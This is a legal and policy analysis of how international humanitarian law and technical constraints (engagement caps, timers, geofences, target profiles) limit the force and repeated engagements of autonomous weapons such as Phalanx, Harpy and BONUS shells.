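# Limits on the force and repeated engagements of autonomous weapons: obligations on users or constraints built into the weapon

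## What is being limited, and who or what can set the limit?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without further human action. Governments discussing these weapons in Geneva have worked with much the same definition. It depends on what the weapon does by itself between activation and firing, not on how advanced it is. It therefore covers a sea mine that explodes when a ship's hull passes over it, but not a remotely piloted drone whose operator picks out each target. Such weapons have been in service for decades. *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), cites a survey of 154 weapon systems with autonomy in some part of targeting, 49 of which could select and attack targets with no human intervention.

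A weapon that can fire without a new order can keep firing without one until its ammunition runs out. Both the kind of force it applies and how often it applies it therefore need limits. These limits can be built into the weapon, imposed as duties on the people who use it, or both. A built-in limit still works when a crew is tired, hurried or careless, but a crew bound by a duty can take account of circumstances that no designer foresaw. States have not settled the matter. They discuss these weapons under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the treaty's November 2026 review conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of unsettled legal status.

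### One use, step by step

The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a small unmanned aircraft with a built-in warhead. It circles over an area until it finds an air-defence radar, then dives into it.

Well before the flight, analysts record the radio signals that enemy radars emit, and engineers encode them as a target profile, the set of sensed conditions under which the weapon will apply force. Before a mission, the user chooses a profile, marks out an area and decides how long the search may last. "User" here covers everyone who plans, decides on or carries out the weapon's use, from the commander to the person at the console. Activation, the human act after which the weapon can apply force by itself, comes next. For a loitering munition, this is usually the launch.

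From that point the munition repeats what *Target profiles*, a 2019 paper by the British weapons-policy non-profit Article 36, calls the "sensor-analysis-force process". A receiver picks up emissions, and software compares them with the profile. If they match and any other conditions hold (the munition is inside its area, the time has not run out), the munition dives and the warhead explodes. If they do not match, it keeps circling.

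At activation, the user knew what kind of target the munition would strike and roughly where and when it would search, but not which radar it would strike, at what moment, or what would be next to it. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, treats this gap as the core problem with autonomous weapons. When a gunner fires an ordinary artillery shell, somebody has chosen the point where it is to land, even though the shell may miss or the intelligence may be wrong. In Article 36's terms, the user of an autonomous weapon applies force to a "what" rather than, as the gunner does, to a "where and when".

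The things a weapon will strike also never quite match the targets the user has in mind, because a sensor can register only certain physical traits. Landmines are the crudest example. A typical anti-personnel mine explodes under a weight of more than about 10 kilograms, and a typical anti-vehicle mine under more than about 150. Designers meant the higher threshold to pick out vehicles, but Article 36 cites research from Loughborough University in which a skipping child could press down with more than 150 kilograms of force. A radar signature is a far more selective profile than a weight, but anything that gives off a close enough signal is still a target, whoever owns it.

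According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons in service in 2019 had human supervisors who watched in real time and could divert or deactivate the weapons. A supervised weapon still meets the definition of an autonomous weapon, because it fires unless a person steps in. The "sentry" guns that some countries have placed along borders do not meet it, because they detect and pick out people by themselves but need a human to authorise each shot.

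### From one engagement to many

An engagement is one application of force by the weapon against one selected target. Harpy can carry out only one, because it destroys itself when it dives into the target. Most guns and missile launchers can resume searching after an engagement, so a single activation can lead to several. The weapon continues until it runs out of ammunition, the time limit expires, no more matching objects appear, or a person switches it off. If it had an engagement cap, which is a maximum number of engagements per activation, it would also stop on reaching that number.

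The standard example of repeated engagement is the Phalanx, a radar-guided, six-barrelled 20-millimetre gun that many navies mount on warships as a last defence against missiles. It fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute, has a range of about 1.5 kilometres, and holds about 1,550 rounds, enough for some twenty seconds of continuous fire. In automatic mode it detects objects approaching the ship fast and on a threatening course, shoots at one, checks the result and turns to the next. A burst of a hundred rounds at one missile is a single engagement, so a full magazine is enough for about fifteen engagements, or two dozen or more with shorter bursts.

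Sensor-fuzed artillery shells lie between Phalanx and Harpy. The Franco-Swedish BONUS and the German SMArt 155 each carry two submunitions, which the shell releases above the target area. As it falls, each submunition scans the ground for the heat and shape of an armoured vehicle. It fires a metal slug down through the vehicle's roof if it finds a match, and otherwise destroys itself. A BONUS submunition can scan up to about 32,000 square metres, a circle roughly 200 metres across.

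| Weapon | Force in one engagement | Most engagements after one activation | How long it can search | Where it can strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | A burst of 20 mm rounds | About 15, at 100 rounds each, before reloading | As long as the crew leaves it in automatic mode | Within about 1.5 km of the ship |
| Harpy NG | One explosive warhead | 1 | Up to nine hours | An area the user marks out, often far from the launcher |
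| BONUS shell | One metal slug per submunition | 2 | Seconds | About 32,000 square metres per submunition |

The nine-hour figure for Harpy NG, the current model, comes from a description quoted in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020).

These weapons cannot be ranked on a single scale. Phalanx, a ship's gun, can engage the most targets, but it defends a small area, usually over open water, against targets that hardly resemble anything civilian. Harpy strikes only once, but perhaps eight hours after anyone last made a decision about it, and at a place the user could not have named. A rule that limited only the number of engagements would therefore not affect Harpy. It would restrict Phalanx most, although Article 36 notes that states have not regarded certain anti-missile systems as excessively problematic.

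Activation and engagement are distinct from two wider units, the attack and the operation. An attack is the legal unit to which international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs the conduct of armed conflict, applies its main rules on protecting civilians. Lawyers disagree about when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins and how many engagements it may contain. An operation is the larger military undertaking, such as a week spent escorting a convoy, during which a crew might activate its gun twenty times and fire it twice.

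The effect of a limit depends on the unit it applies to. If a rule allows ten engagements per activation, a crew that has used its ten can activate the gun again. The rule creates a pause in which a person must act, which may be very useful, but it doesn't cap the total. Ten per operation would cap the total, but might leave the ship defenceless on the last day. The effect of allowing ten per attack depends on how "attack" is defined. Launching several weapons together complicates the count further. One order can launch a dozen Harpys, so one human decision can lead to up to twelve engagements even though each Harpy can engage only once.

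The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under the CCW, chose the widest of these units in its draft of December 2025. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) calls on states to restrict "the scale of the operation", including the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements that the weapon can undertake autonomously, but gives no figure for any of them.

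### The nature of the force

Limits on the nature of force concern the munition, how far its effects spread, and whether the weapon aims at people or at objects.

How far the effects spread matters more with an autonomous weapon than with an aimed one. A commander who has chosen the point of impact can study its surroundings, but one who knows only the search area has to consider every place in it where a match might occur, plus a margin around the edge as wide as the blast. That margin is small for a BONUS submunition, which sends a single slug into the roof of one vehicle, but for a large fragmentation warhead it could include whole streets outside the search area. Article 36 likewise says that a warhead that throws blast and fragments over a wide area does much more harm to its surroundings than a bullet or a single projectile, and that the user cannot know in advance what those surroundings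 will be. Boulanin and colleagues expect the user to know at least the type and number of munitions that the weapon can deliver in an attack.

Designers sometimes build the restriction into the round. When a Phalanx gun on a ship misses, its shots fall into the sea. The United States Army's land version, which protects bases from rockets and mortar bombs, fires rounds that self-destruct in the air because misses would otherwise fall on people living nearby.

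A weapon's target profile mostly determines whether it aims at people or objects. In 2019, according to the ICRC, no autonomous weapon in use directly attacked people without human authorisation. Those in service attacked missiles, aircraft, vehicles, ships and radars. One reason for treating people and objects differently is that a soldier may surrender or be wounded within seconds, and can then no longer be lawfully attacked, while the legal status of a missile in flight doesn't change. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that weapons aimed at people would probably need closer human control in all circumstances. There is also an ethical objection to reducing a person to a pattern of sensor data, which applies to combatants as much as to civilians.

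However, the distinction between people and objects is not clear-cut. Tanks and radar stations have crews, and an incoming rocket is one of the few targets with nobody inside. A weapon whose target profile contains only objects can therefore still kill people, although it does not select them as individual targets.

### Repetition

The number of engagements depends on three quantities: how much ammunition the weapon has, how large an area it searches and how long it searches. A rough formula shows how they combine. If objects that match the profile turn up at an average rate of $\lambda$ per square kilometre per hour, a weapon that searches $A$ square kilometres for $T$ hours will come across about $\lambda A T$ of them. With enough ammunition for $M$ engagements, the number it carries out will be around

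$$N \approx \min(M,\ \lambda A T).$$

Doubling the area therefore increases the expected number of engagements about as much as doubling the time, until the ammunition runs out. This is why limits on area and duration also limit repeated engagements, even when no one has set a maximum number. For a weapon like Harpy, with $M = 1$, a longer search makes the single engagement more likely to happen, and more likely to happen in conditions that the user did not foresee.

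As Article 36 points out, the relevant $T$ is how long the sensor-analysis-force process runs, not the flight time, and a user can instruct a munition to run the process for only part of the flight. If a Harpy spends two hours in transit with its attack function off and then searches for twenty minutes, $T$ is twenty minutes.

Article 36 argues that where a profile may produce false matches, each further run of the process adds to the risk of striking something unintended. If, for illustration, each engagement independently had a 2 per cent chance of striking the wrong thing, the chance of at least one error over thirty engagements would be $1 - 0.98^{30}$, or about 45 per cent.

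That sum is correct only if the errors are independent, and with machines they often will not be. If a profile happens to fit a common type of civilian lorry, the weapon will hit every such lorry it meets, rather than one in fifty. The average error rate from testing is a poor guide to this case, because it depends on how many of those lorries were on the test range. A cap on engagements is most useful here. It cannot prevent the first mistake, but it can stop the weapon from repeating it until the ammunition runs out. A user who is watching may do the same, if there is time.

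Neither kind of limit makes the other unnecessary. Twenty engagements with small rounds over empty sea may endanger nobody, while a single large warhead in a town can kill dozens. Where a weapon is used also matters, even when its force and number of submunitions stay the same. According to a legal commentary quoted by Article 36, firing shells such as BONUS and SMArt 155, which carry two submunitions each, into a desert full of military vehicles is more likely to be lawful than firing them where civilian and military vehicles mix, because the shells match heat and shape and do not themselves distinguish military from civilian objects.

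### Where a limit can sit

Limits on how long a weapon may search can take different forms, which fail in quite different ways. A munition may run out of fuel after nine hours. Its operator may set a timer for forty minutes. Or the operator may have orders to switch it off after forty minutes, with nothing in the machine to do so if the operator forgets.

A fixed limit is set in design or manufacture, and the user cannot change it. Examples include the fuel tank, Harpy's single warhead, and the two submunitions in a BONUS shell and their self-destruct mechanism. Many fixed limits restrain the weapon even though designers chose them for reasons of weight and cost, not restraint.

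The timer is a configurable limit, which the user sets for each mission and the weapon enforces. Boulanin and colleagues describe several such limits, including boundaries on the search area, lists of places the weapon must not strike, and fail-safe mechanisms. Users calibrate these mechanisms before launch so that the weapon stops, returns or destroys itself if it leaves its boundaries or malfunctions. An engagement cap could also be configurable, set at three engagements for one mission and fifteen for another.

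The order to switch off is a user obligation with no technical constraint behind it, and so is much of present practice. The ICRC's list of the conditions that limited autonomous weapons in 2019 includes both hardware constraints and users' choices. Most of the weapons could not move about. Militaries also chose to use them at sea or around bases, where there were fewer civilians, and mostly turned on the autonomous modes for limited periods. Nothing in a Phalanx prevents a crew from leaving it in automatic mode as the ship enters a busy harbour.

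Law can govern fixed and configurable limits as well as limits that exist only as obligations on the user. The GGE on LAWS draft repeats the accepted position that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". A treaty that required every loitering munition to carry a timer would still be a rule for the people who order, build and buy the munitions. The three kinds of limit differ when a user wants one more engagement than the limit allows. With a fixed limit, the weapon cannot carry it out. With a configurable limit, it can do so only if somebody chose a higher value beforehand, and that person can later answer for the choice. If there is only an obligation, the weapon fires and any consequences come afterwards.

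Proposals often leave open who or what should set the limit. Article 36 suggests a duty to ensure that the number of applications of force in an attack is "set or controlled" so that a commander can meet their legal obligations. A timer, a cap or an operator monitoring the attack could each satisfy that wording. Article 36 also considered firm numerical limits, but found that any figure would perhaps inevitably be arbitrary because the weapons differ so much.

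Some arrangements combine a limit enforced by the machine with a human decision. The main one is re-authorisation, in which the weapon stops after a set number of engagements, or a set time, and may continue only if a person authorises it again.

Limits set in software are harder to classify as fixed or configurable than limits set by hardware. A BONUS shell carries two submunitions and nobody in the field can add a third, but an update can change a cap that exists only as a number in a program. Whether such a cap counts as fixed depends on who can change it. If technicians in the unit that fires the weapon can do so before a mission, the limit is configurable, even if the manufacturer calls it fixed.

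## How many engagements may one human decision cover under existing law?

No treaty specifies how many engagements one human decision may cover. Lawyers work out an answer from general rules on attacks, most of them in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The Protocol sets out what attackers must check for each attack, but it doesn't specify how many engagements one attack may contain, so it also leaves open how often people must repeat the checks.

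### What the Protocol requires

Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", whether offensive or defensive. A crew whose gun only shoots down incoming missiles is therefore carrying out attacks and has the same duties as a bomber crew.

Article 51 forbids indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at "a specific military objective", or uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. A military objective is an object that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction would bring a definite advantage at the time. Tanks and warships qualify by nature, while a hotel qualifies only while troops are using it. The article also forbids bombarding several clearly separate military objectives in a town or other concentration of civilians as though they were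 one. A commander who finds three enemy headquarters spread across a town may attack each of them but may not shell the whole town.

The rule of proportionality in Articles 51 and 57 forbids an attack that may be expected to cause civilian harm "excessive" in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

The other duties in Article 57 fall mainly on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military objectives. They must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. If several targets offer a similar military advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. They must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. With a weapon that engages repeatedly, this last duty matters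 most after a first mistake. A user who learns that the weapon has struck a civilian lorry could hardly justify letting it keep searching among similar lorries.

The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025, pairs each of these prohibitions and duties with a rule of customary law. Customary law arises from what states do in the belief that the law requires it. It also binds states that have never joined the Protocol, including the United States, India and Israel.

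### Where one attack ends and the next begins

Suppose a crew activates a Phalanx and it engages six missiles. On a narrow reading of Article 49, these are six attacks, and each needs its own assessment. Some of the 27 legal experts at a Stockholm workshop held that "every shot is an attack" (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, 2023). If a person must also make each assessment at the moment of firing, no autonomous weapon could comply, because by definition nobody intervenes at that moment.

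On a wide reading, one assessment may cover a class of targets within a bounded area and time. The United States, the best-known supporter of this approach, considers that a single firing may be only part of an attack and that merely activating a weapon may not be an attack. According to Bruun and colleagues, it accepts some uncertainty about when and where the weapon will apply force, provided that the weapon keeps to its target profile and to an area fixed in advance.

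The ICRC treats each selection and engagement of a target as a separate attack, and holds that each of these attacks begins when a human activates the weapon. It reasons that under the law only humans may make the legal assessments for an attack, and they have no opportunity to make them after activation. It also cites the CCW's 1996 protocol on landmines, under which several rules that normally govern attacks apply from the moment a soldier lays the mine.

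| Reading | What one attack is | When a person must assess it | Attacks if a Phalanx engages six missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | One engagement | When the weapon engages | 6 |
| ICRC | One engagement | At activation, for every engagement that might follow | 6 |
| Wide | All engagements of one class of target in a set area and time | Beforehand, for the class as a whole | 1 |

Lawyers are similarly divided over the phrase "a specific military objective". Traditionally, they have taken it to mean one person or object that the attacker has identified. Some of the Stockholm experts thought it could also mean a class of objectives, such as the tanks of an enemy brigade. Others replied that this would lump separate objectives together, which Article 51 forbids.

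That reply is strongest in towns, because the ban on treating separate objectives as one applies only where civilians are concentrated. Even there it fits imperfectly, because an artillery barrage that treats three headquarters as one target also hits the houses between them, while a weapon that strikes six tanks with six separate projectiles does not hit the ground in between. One can still object that the human decision treated the tanks as one target even though the weapon struck them separately, but whether that matters depends on what one thinks the law is for.

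*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) identifies two views of IHL behind many of these disputes. Some states and experts see IHL as a set of limits on effects, which militaries may respect with any combination of people and machines. Others think it also requires humans to make the evaluations. Under the first view, one decision may cover as many engagements as the weapon can carry out within those limits, while under the second it may cover only as many as a person can meaningfully evaluate.

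### Measuring advantage over the attack as a whole

A separate dispute concerns how to assess military advantage when judging proportionality. Ten states, including Australia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, have declared that they assess it for an attack as a whole, not only for isolated or particular parts. The United States takes the same position in its military manual.

There is a good practical reason to judge an operation as a whole. Destroying one radar in a network of ten may achieve almost nothing, since the other nine can cover the gap, but destroying all ten may let aircraft through. If planners had to value each radar alone, no single strike might seem to justify any civilian harm, even though the whole operation would clearly justify some.

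Assessing all the strikes together carries the opposite danger. If nine radars stand in empty desert and the tenth beside a school, the advantage gained from destroying the nine can make the harm at the school look acceptable, even though destroying the tenth may add little military advantage once the network has collapsed. The ICRC accepts that a user who sends loitering munitions against an air-defence system may judge the value of each strike in light of the whole attack, provided that the attack is "a finite event with defined limits" and the strikes are linked by more than a shared activation, for instance because they serve to destroy one composite objective.

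The declarations therefore give limited support to the wide reading. They concern how military advantage is measured, and a planner who assesses the combined advantage of attacking ten radars must still do everything feasible to verify that each one is a radar.

### Sari on verification

In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, starts from the duty of verification and divides it into four elements. The attacker must gather information, assess its reliability, decide whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirm that the object about to be struck is the one the information and decision relate to. Sari calls the last element individuation.

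In an ordinary air strike, different people carry out these elements at different times. Analysts at headquarters assemble a file on the target and others check its sources. Lawyers and commanders then approve the target, perhaps weeks before the strike. The aircrew completes the duty by positively identifying the building or vehicle when they reach it. Approval alone would not be enough, because the target may have changed since then. For example, an enemy headquarters building stops being a military objective once its staff have moved elsewhere.

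Sari argues that the duty to verify targets concerns specific objects and cannot be met for a category. An attacker may know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the object a sensor has detected is a launcher or a lorry. The wording of Article 57, "the objectives to be attacked", supports this, as do the decisions of war crimes tribunals. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb commander during the siege of Sarajevo, the appeals judges looked at individual incidents and refused to judge the lawfulness of attacks by the character of the zones where they took place. That reasoning also counts against "kill boxes", areas of heavy fighting in which, according to Boulanin and colleagues, some states presume that anyone or anything present is a legitimate target.

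Two configurations modelled on real weapons show how people and an autonomous weapon can divide the work of targeting. In the first, based on Harpy, people complete the legal classification before launch by deciding that hostile air-defence radars are military objectives and setting how close a match must be. The munition gathers some of the information, assesses its reliability and identifies a particular emitter as one of those radars. Sari considers the munition's share modest because the radar emission it detects is the feature that defines the category, and because it dives as soon as it confirms a match, so it need not track the target for long. If the radar stops emitting before impact, the munition aborts the attack.

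The second configuration is based on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb made by the Israeli company Rafael that can recognise targets from camera images. Normally the operator assigns each bomb a particular target. Sari imagines a more autonomous use, in which the weapon searches an area for both mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns, classifies and ranks what it finds, and divides its attack among the targets. People still define the categories and the ranking criteria. But the weapon now identifies targets by learned visual features, which are only proxies for the legally relevant ones, and must track a chosen vehicle until impact. If it also adjusted its own target profiles as it learned, it would begin to change the legal classification that people had given it.

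In both configurations, the user has no specific object to single out at activation, so the user cannot yet fully fulfil the duty. Sari holds that other duties also remain to be fulfilled, because nobody can weigh the civilian harm from a strike, choose the least harmful means or prefer one target to another before knowing which objects are in question.

Sari sees three ways to deal with the duties that remain. The weapon can send its sensor data back to a person, who completes the assessment, though this is somewhat slower. It can complete the assessment itself, although almost everyone agrees that present systems cannot judge proportionality. Or its designers can make it break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which requires less advanced technology but makes the weapon much less useful.

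Sari does not conclude from this that autonomous weapons are unlawful. Article 57 places the duty on people but does not specify what instruments they may use to perform it. If people could feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine, the law requires them to take part, other things being equal. If their involvement would forfeit the whole military advantage and the machine is reliable enough, the machine may carry out all four elements. Sari thus requires every target to be verified but is flexible about who or what verifies it. A weapon that could verify targets well enough might make fifty engagements after one activation, if the other duties were met for each.

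Sari uses this point to argue against the ICRC. If only humans may make legal assessments, and one necessary assessment is impossible before activation, then every autonomous weapon is unlawful, which the ICRC does not believe. This argument applies to a weapon that searches a large and varied area, but it is much weaker in a setting so restricted that anything matching the profile is certain to be a lawful target. A captain on the open sea, with no friendly or civilian aircraft near, may know that anything flying at the ship at missile speed is an enemy missile. Identifying it individually would then add nothing to what the captain already knew at activation.

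### Reasonable judgement beforehand

Others think Sari asks for more than the Protocol requires. The duty to verify is one of effort rather than result. An ICRC draft from the 1970s said that planners "shall ensure" that their targets were military, but states rejected this as unrealistic and chose to require "everything feasible" instead. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it declared that commanders necessarily decide on the basis of the information reasonably available to them at the time. In the appeal of Radovan Karadžić, the wartime Bosnian Serb leader, the judges asked whether the attacker could reasonably have believed that the object was serving military action. The legal scholar Marco Sassòli, whom Sari cites, accepts that planners may be far from the attack in time and place, as long as they define the parameters of the weapon's attack and make sure the weapon has the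 information it needs to apply them.

On this view, a user who has tested the profile, studied the area and set a short search has done what the law requires, so a later mistake, however tragic, may not be a violation. As Bruun and colleagues note, states broadly accept that unintended incidents need not breach IHL if the people responsible took enough care, but they have not agreed how much is enough.

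Sari agrees that the duty is one of effort. The disagreement is over whether a judgement about a class of objects, made hours earlier, counts as an effort to verify the particular object. The argument from reasonable judgement is harder to make here because the user's ignorance is partly of the user's own making. Unlike an infantry officer under fire, who cannot choose to get more information, someone who launches a weapon that will later pick its own target has chosen to act on less. The ICRC holds that using an autonomous weapon cannot itself excuse a failure to take precautions that another available weapon would have allowed.

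States set their standards of certainty for each target, and these standards do not tighten as the number of targets grows. Norway asks that a target be "more likely than not" lawful, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. If a weapon's matches are correct nine times in ten, every engagement meets Norway's standard, but a user who allows fifteen engagements should expect one or two wrong strikes. An advance judgement about the class of targets has to take that total into account, because the user could easily have foreseen it.

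On proportionality, though, the advance view is stronger than Sari's. The Protocol forbids launching an attack that "may be expected" to cause excessive harm. This calls for a forecast, and a user can forecast harm across an area without knowing which object the weapon will select. If the rule applied only after the weapon had selected a target, someone who launched the weapon over a crowded district would not yet have broken the rule, although the launch might still be indiscriminate.

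### Why an attack needs bounds

The ICRC calls for strict limits because it is difficult to forecast what an autonomous weapon will strike. The user must ensure that every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and period of activation, which is feasible only if few outcomes are possible. If a user activates a weapon against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it, the ICRC considers the attack indiscriminate, even if the weapon hits only troop carriers. The user may be unable to forecast at all if a weapon goes on learning after activation, or if a swarm's behaviour emerges from the interaction of its members. The ICRC compares this to "blind firing".

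Read literally, "every possible strike" would be a stricter test than the law applies to other weapons, since an artillery officer need not rule out every conceivable accident. The ICRC qualifies it by asking users to account for changes that are reasonably foreseeable and relevant. With that qualification, its position is closer to the argument for reasonable judgement than it first appears. Both require the user to forecast, and they differ mainly over how much uncertainty a lawful forecast may contain.

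The non-profit Article 36 reaches a similar conclusion from the structure of the rules. As Bruun and colleagues summarise its argument, the rules work only if attacks have limits. Without them, a commander could activate a weapon across a whole province for a month, call the month one attack and make one assessment on the first day. Every duty would formally apply, but none would require anyone to reassess the situation before the month was over, unless something plainly went wrong. Article 36 (2024) therefore told the UN Secretary-General that users should limit duration and area enough to "meaningfully apply existing legal rules". The argument establishes that some limit must exist, but not whether it should be ten minutes or an hour.

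Phalanx easily passes both tests on the open sea. The missiles it may engage are alike and military by nature, and its short range limits the area, so a forecast that holds for one engagement holds nearly as well for fifteen. The number of engagements is hardly a legal problem here, but the time the gun spends in automatic mode could be. If the crew leaves it in that mode as civilian aircraft or boats come into range, they can no longer rely on the forecast they made on the open sea, even for a first engagement. Article 36 considers such systems acceptable partly because their operators can control where and for how long they function.

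Harpy strikes only once, but its user must consider every radar that might begin emitting anywhere in the search area for up to nine hours. Air-defence radars are military by nature, which helps with distinction but not with proportionality, because a mobile radar may have moved next to a block of flats since the launch. A nine-hour search over a populated region could therefore fail the ICRC's test even with a single engagement, while a twenty-minute search over an area the user has just surveyed might pass.

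A BONUS shell's design tightly limits the time and area of its search. Its two submunitions look for targets for only seconds, so an observer's report from a minute earlier is still a fair guide to what lies below. These limits do not ensure that the vehicles below are all military. One order to fire twenty shells could lawfully produce up to forty engagements if they are, but even the two engagements from a single shell might be too many if civilian vehicles are among them.

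Existing law restricts the variety of situations that one decision may cover much more directly than it restricts the number of engagements. A limit on number would also tend to limit variety, because a weapon that keeps engaging will usually meet more varied circumstances. The ICRC regards a limit on the number of strikes in one operation as essential to a sound proportionality assessment, but it asks states to write that limit into a new treaty, and existing law's general rules set no maximum number.

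### How the kind of force changes the answer

Some kinds of force, such as chemical and biological agents, are unlawful no matter how rarely a weapon uses them or whether it delivers them autonomously. For lawful munitions, the kind of force matters mainly because it affects whether an attack is proportionate and whether the attacker has met the duty to choose the least harmful feasible means.

With an aimed weapon, planners can fit the munition to the target, using a small bomb for a vehicle near houses and a large one for a bunker in open country. A loitering munition carries the same warhead wherever it finds its target, so the user must choose the warhead before knowing the target's surroundings. A warhead suited to the average location would be too large for some others. If every foreseeable strike must be lawful, the user has to choose a warhead that would be acceptable in the most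 sensitive part of the search area, or exclude that part.

A less destructive munition therefore lets one decision cover a larger area. Firing a BONUS slug at an enemy tank may be proportionate almost anywhere, while the user of a large fragmentation warhead would need a smaller area, a shorter search or a new decision before each strike.

Safety features built into the munition help reduce the expected harm, but the ICRC says that neither a self-deactivation mechanism nor a sensor-based fuse fulfils the duty of precaution by itself. The user must still consider whether another weapon would endanger civilians less. If two autonomous weapons would do the same job and only one allows a person to intervene quickly, the law may require the user to choose that one.

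### Policing

All of this assumes targets that a party to a conflict may attack because of what they are. Police officers have no such targets, and neither do soldiers keeping order or guarding a border in peacetime. Human rights law governs their use of force. The UN's *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials* (1990) permit intentional lethal use of firearms only when "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". Officers should normally identify themselves and give a warning first.

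In war, a soldier may shoot an enemy combatant who poses no danger at that moment, unless the combatant has surrendered or is out of action through wounds or sickness. A police officer may not shoot a suspect for belonging to a group. The officer needs a reason specific to that person at that moment, and the reason can disappear after one shot, when the person falls or drops the weapon. In policing, one decision can therefore hardly authorise a series of lethal engagements against people, however short the period or small the area. Even a perfectly accurate target profile would establish only that a person belongs to a category, which never justifies a police shooting.

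Human rights courts also examine the planning behind a shooting. In *McCann v United Kingdom* (1995), soldiers had shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army in Gibraltar. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers honestly believed the three were about to set off a bomb, but found that the authorities had violated the right to life by how they planned and controlled the operation. A police force that deployed an autonomous weapon would have to justify both the plan and each use of force that followed. Repeated engagements are easier to justify when the targets are unmanned, such as a succession of drones approaching an airport, because the risk to life is then mainly to people underneath.

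## What can a limit built into the weapon do, and what does it miss?

Existing law sets no maximum number of engagements for one human decision, but engineers can build one into the weapon. Technical constraints, the limits that a weapon's hardware or software enforces by itself, range from the size of a magazine to a program that halts the weapon until a person authorises it to continue. They differ in what the weapon must measure. A magazine requires no measurement, a timer requires only a clock, a geographic boundary requires an accurate position, and a restricted target profile requires the weapon to recognise objects correctly. A limit that depends more on measurement can fail in more ways and gives an enemy more ways to interfere with it.

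### Limits on the force of each engagement

The warhead is the firmest limit on the nature of force. A munition with two kilograms of explosive cannot produce the blast of fifty, whatever its software does. The way it detonates also matters, because a warhead that bursts above the ground scatters fragments much further than one that explodes inside the vehicle it hits. If a weapon has only one kind of munition, its designer decides most of these effects before any unit receives the weapon.

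When a weapon carries several kinds of munition, software has to impose the limit. For example, a drone armed with a small missile and a large bomb could have a rule that blocks the bomb within 500 metres of any building on a protected list. Article 36 thinks future target profiles might trigger one type of force rather than another, so that the weapon would match the munition to what it detects. That could reduce harm, but it would replace a physical limit with one that works only if the weapon identifies its surroundings correctly.

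Limiting the force of each engagement does not limit repetition, since a weapon with small warheads can still use all of them. A rule that limited only repetition would give designers a reason to fit larger warheads, because each permitted engagement would then achieve more.

### Limits on repetition

A magazine's capacity limits repeated engagements without any software. However, it limits the number of rounds rather than the number of targets, and reloading restores the full allowance. A crew under attack will reload as fast as it can, even if no one has asked whether the weapon is hitting the right targets.

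With an engagement counter, software adds one to a total each time the weapon engages a target and withholds the firing signal when the total reaches the cap. Because the counter monitors only the weapon's own actions, bad weather and enemy deception hardly affect it. If the counter is part of the targeting program, however, a single fault could disable both, which is a reason to put it in a separate circuit that cuts power to the firing mechanism. Even a counter that works perfectly counts every engagement the same, wherever it happens.

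A timer does little to limit repeated engagements if matching objects all appear at once, since a gun like Phalanx can empty its magazine in well under a minute. It is more useful for preventing the user's assessment from going out of date, but that depends on when the timer starts. Article 36 proposes separate duties to control how long the weapon searches and to keep the search close enough in time to the human legal judgement that the judgement is still relevant. A munition that flies for two hours and then searches for twenty minutes would comply with a twenty-minute search limit, but its user's information would already be two hours old when the search began. Enforcing both duties would require two timers, one starting when the search begins and the other at the user's last assessment.

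A geographic boundary, or geofence, stops the weapon from applying force outside a marked area. The weapon finds its position using satellite navigation or instruments that track its movement, then compares it with stored coordinates. An enemy can jam or falsify satellite signals, and onboard instruments drift over time, so a cautious designer shrinks the permitted area by the expected error. The boundary must also apply to the point of impact, because a gun inside the permitted area can fire out of it. Boulanin and colleagues also describe the reverse, in which users mark schools, hospitals and places where civilians are likely to be as areas the weapon must not strike. Both kinds of boundary depend on a map, and civilians may move after it is drawn.

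A geofence is still simpler than some constraints researchers have considered. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use advanced AI to overpower them, discusses weapons that could fire only in response to an attack. Such a weapon would have to classify a complex event, and both sides would have a motive to deceive it. Its owner might want to unlock it without having been attacked, and an enemy might want to keep it locked during a real attack. A geofence requires only the weapon's position, and the study suggests that such narrow constraints may be both harder to deceive and easier for states to agree on. By the same reasoning, counters and timers should be even harder to deceive and easier to agree on.

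A restricted target profile limits which objects the weapon can engage, and therefore how often it engages. Narrow profiles match fewer civilian objects, but they also miss real targets whose signals are slightly unusual. Article 36 adds that profiles built by machine learning can falsely match objects that, to a person, don't resemble the intended target. Testers may therefore never think to try those objects.

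The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends that states restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature and ban target profiles that represent people. A bus that carries soldiers may be back in purely civilian use by the time of the strike, which is much less likely with a tank. The weapon can enforce only the target profile, not the legal category, so people have to establish beforehand that whatever is likely to match the profile in that area is military by nature.

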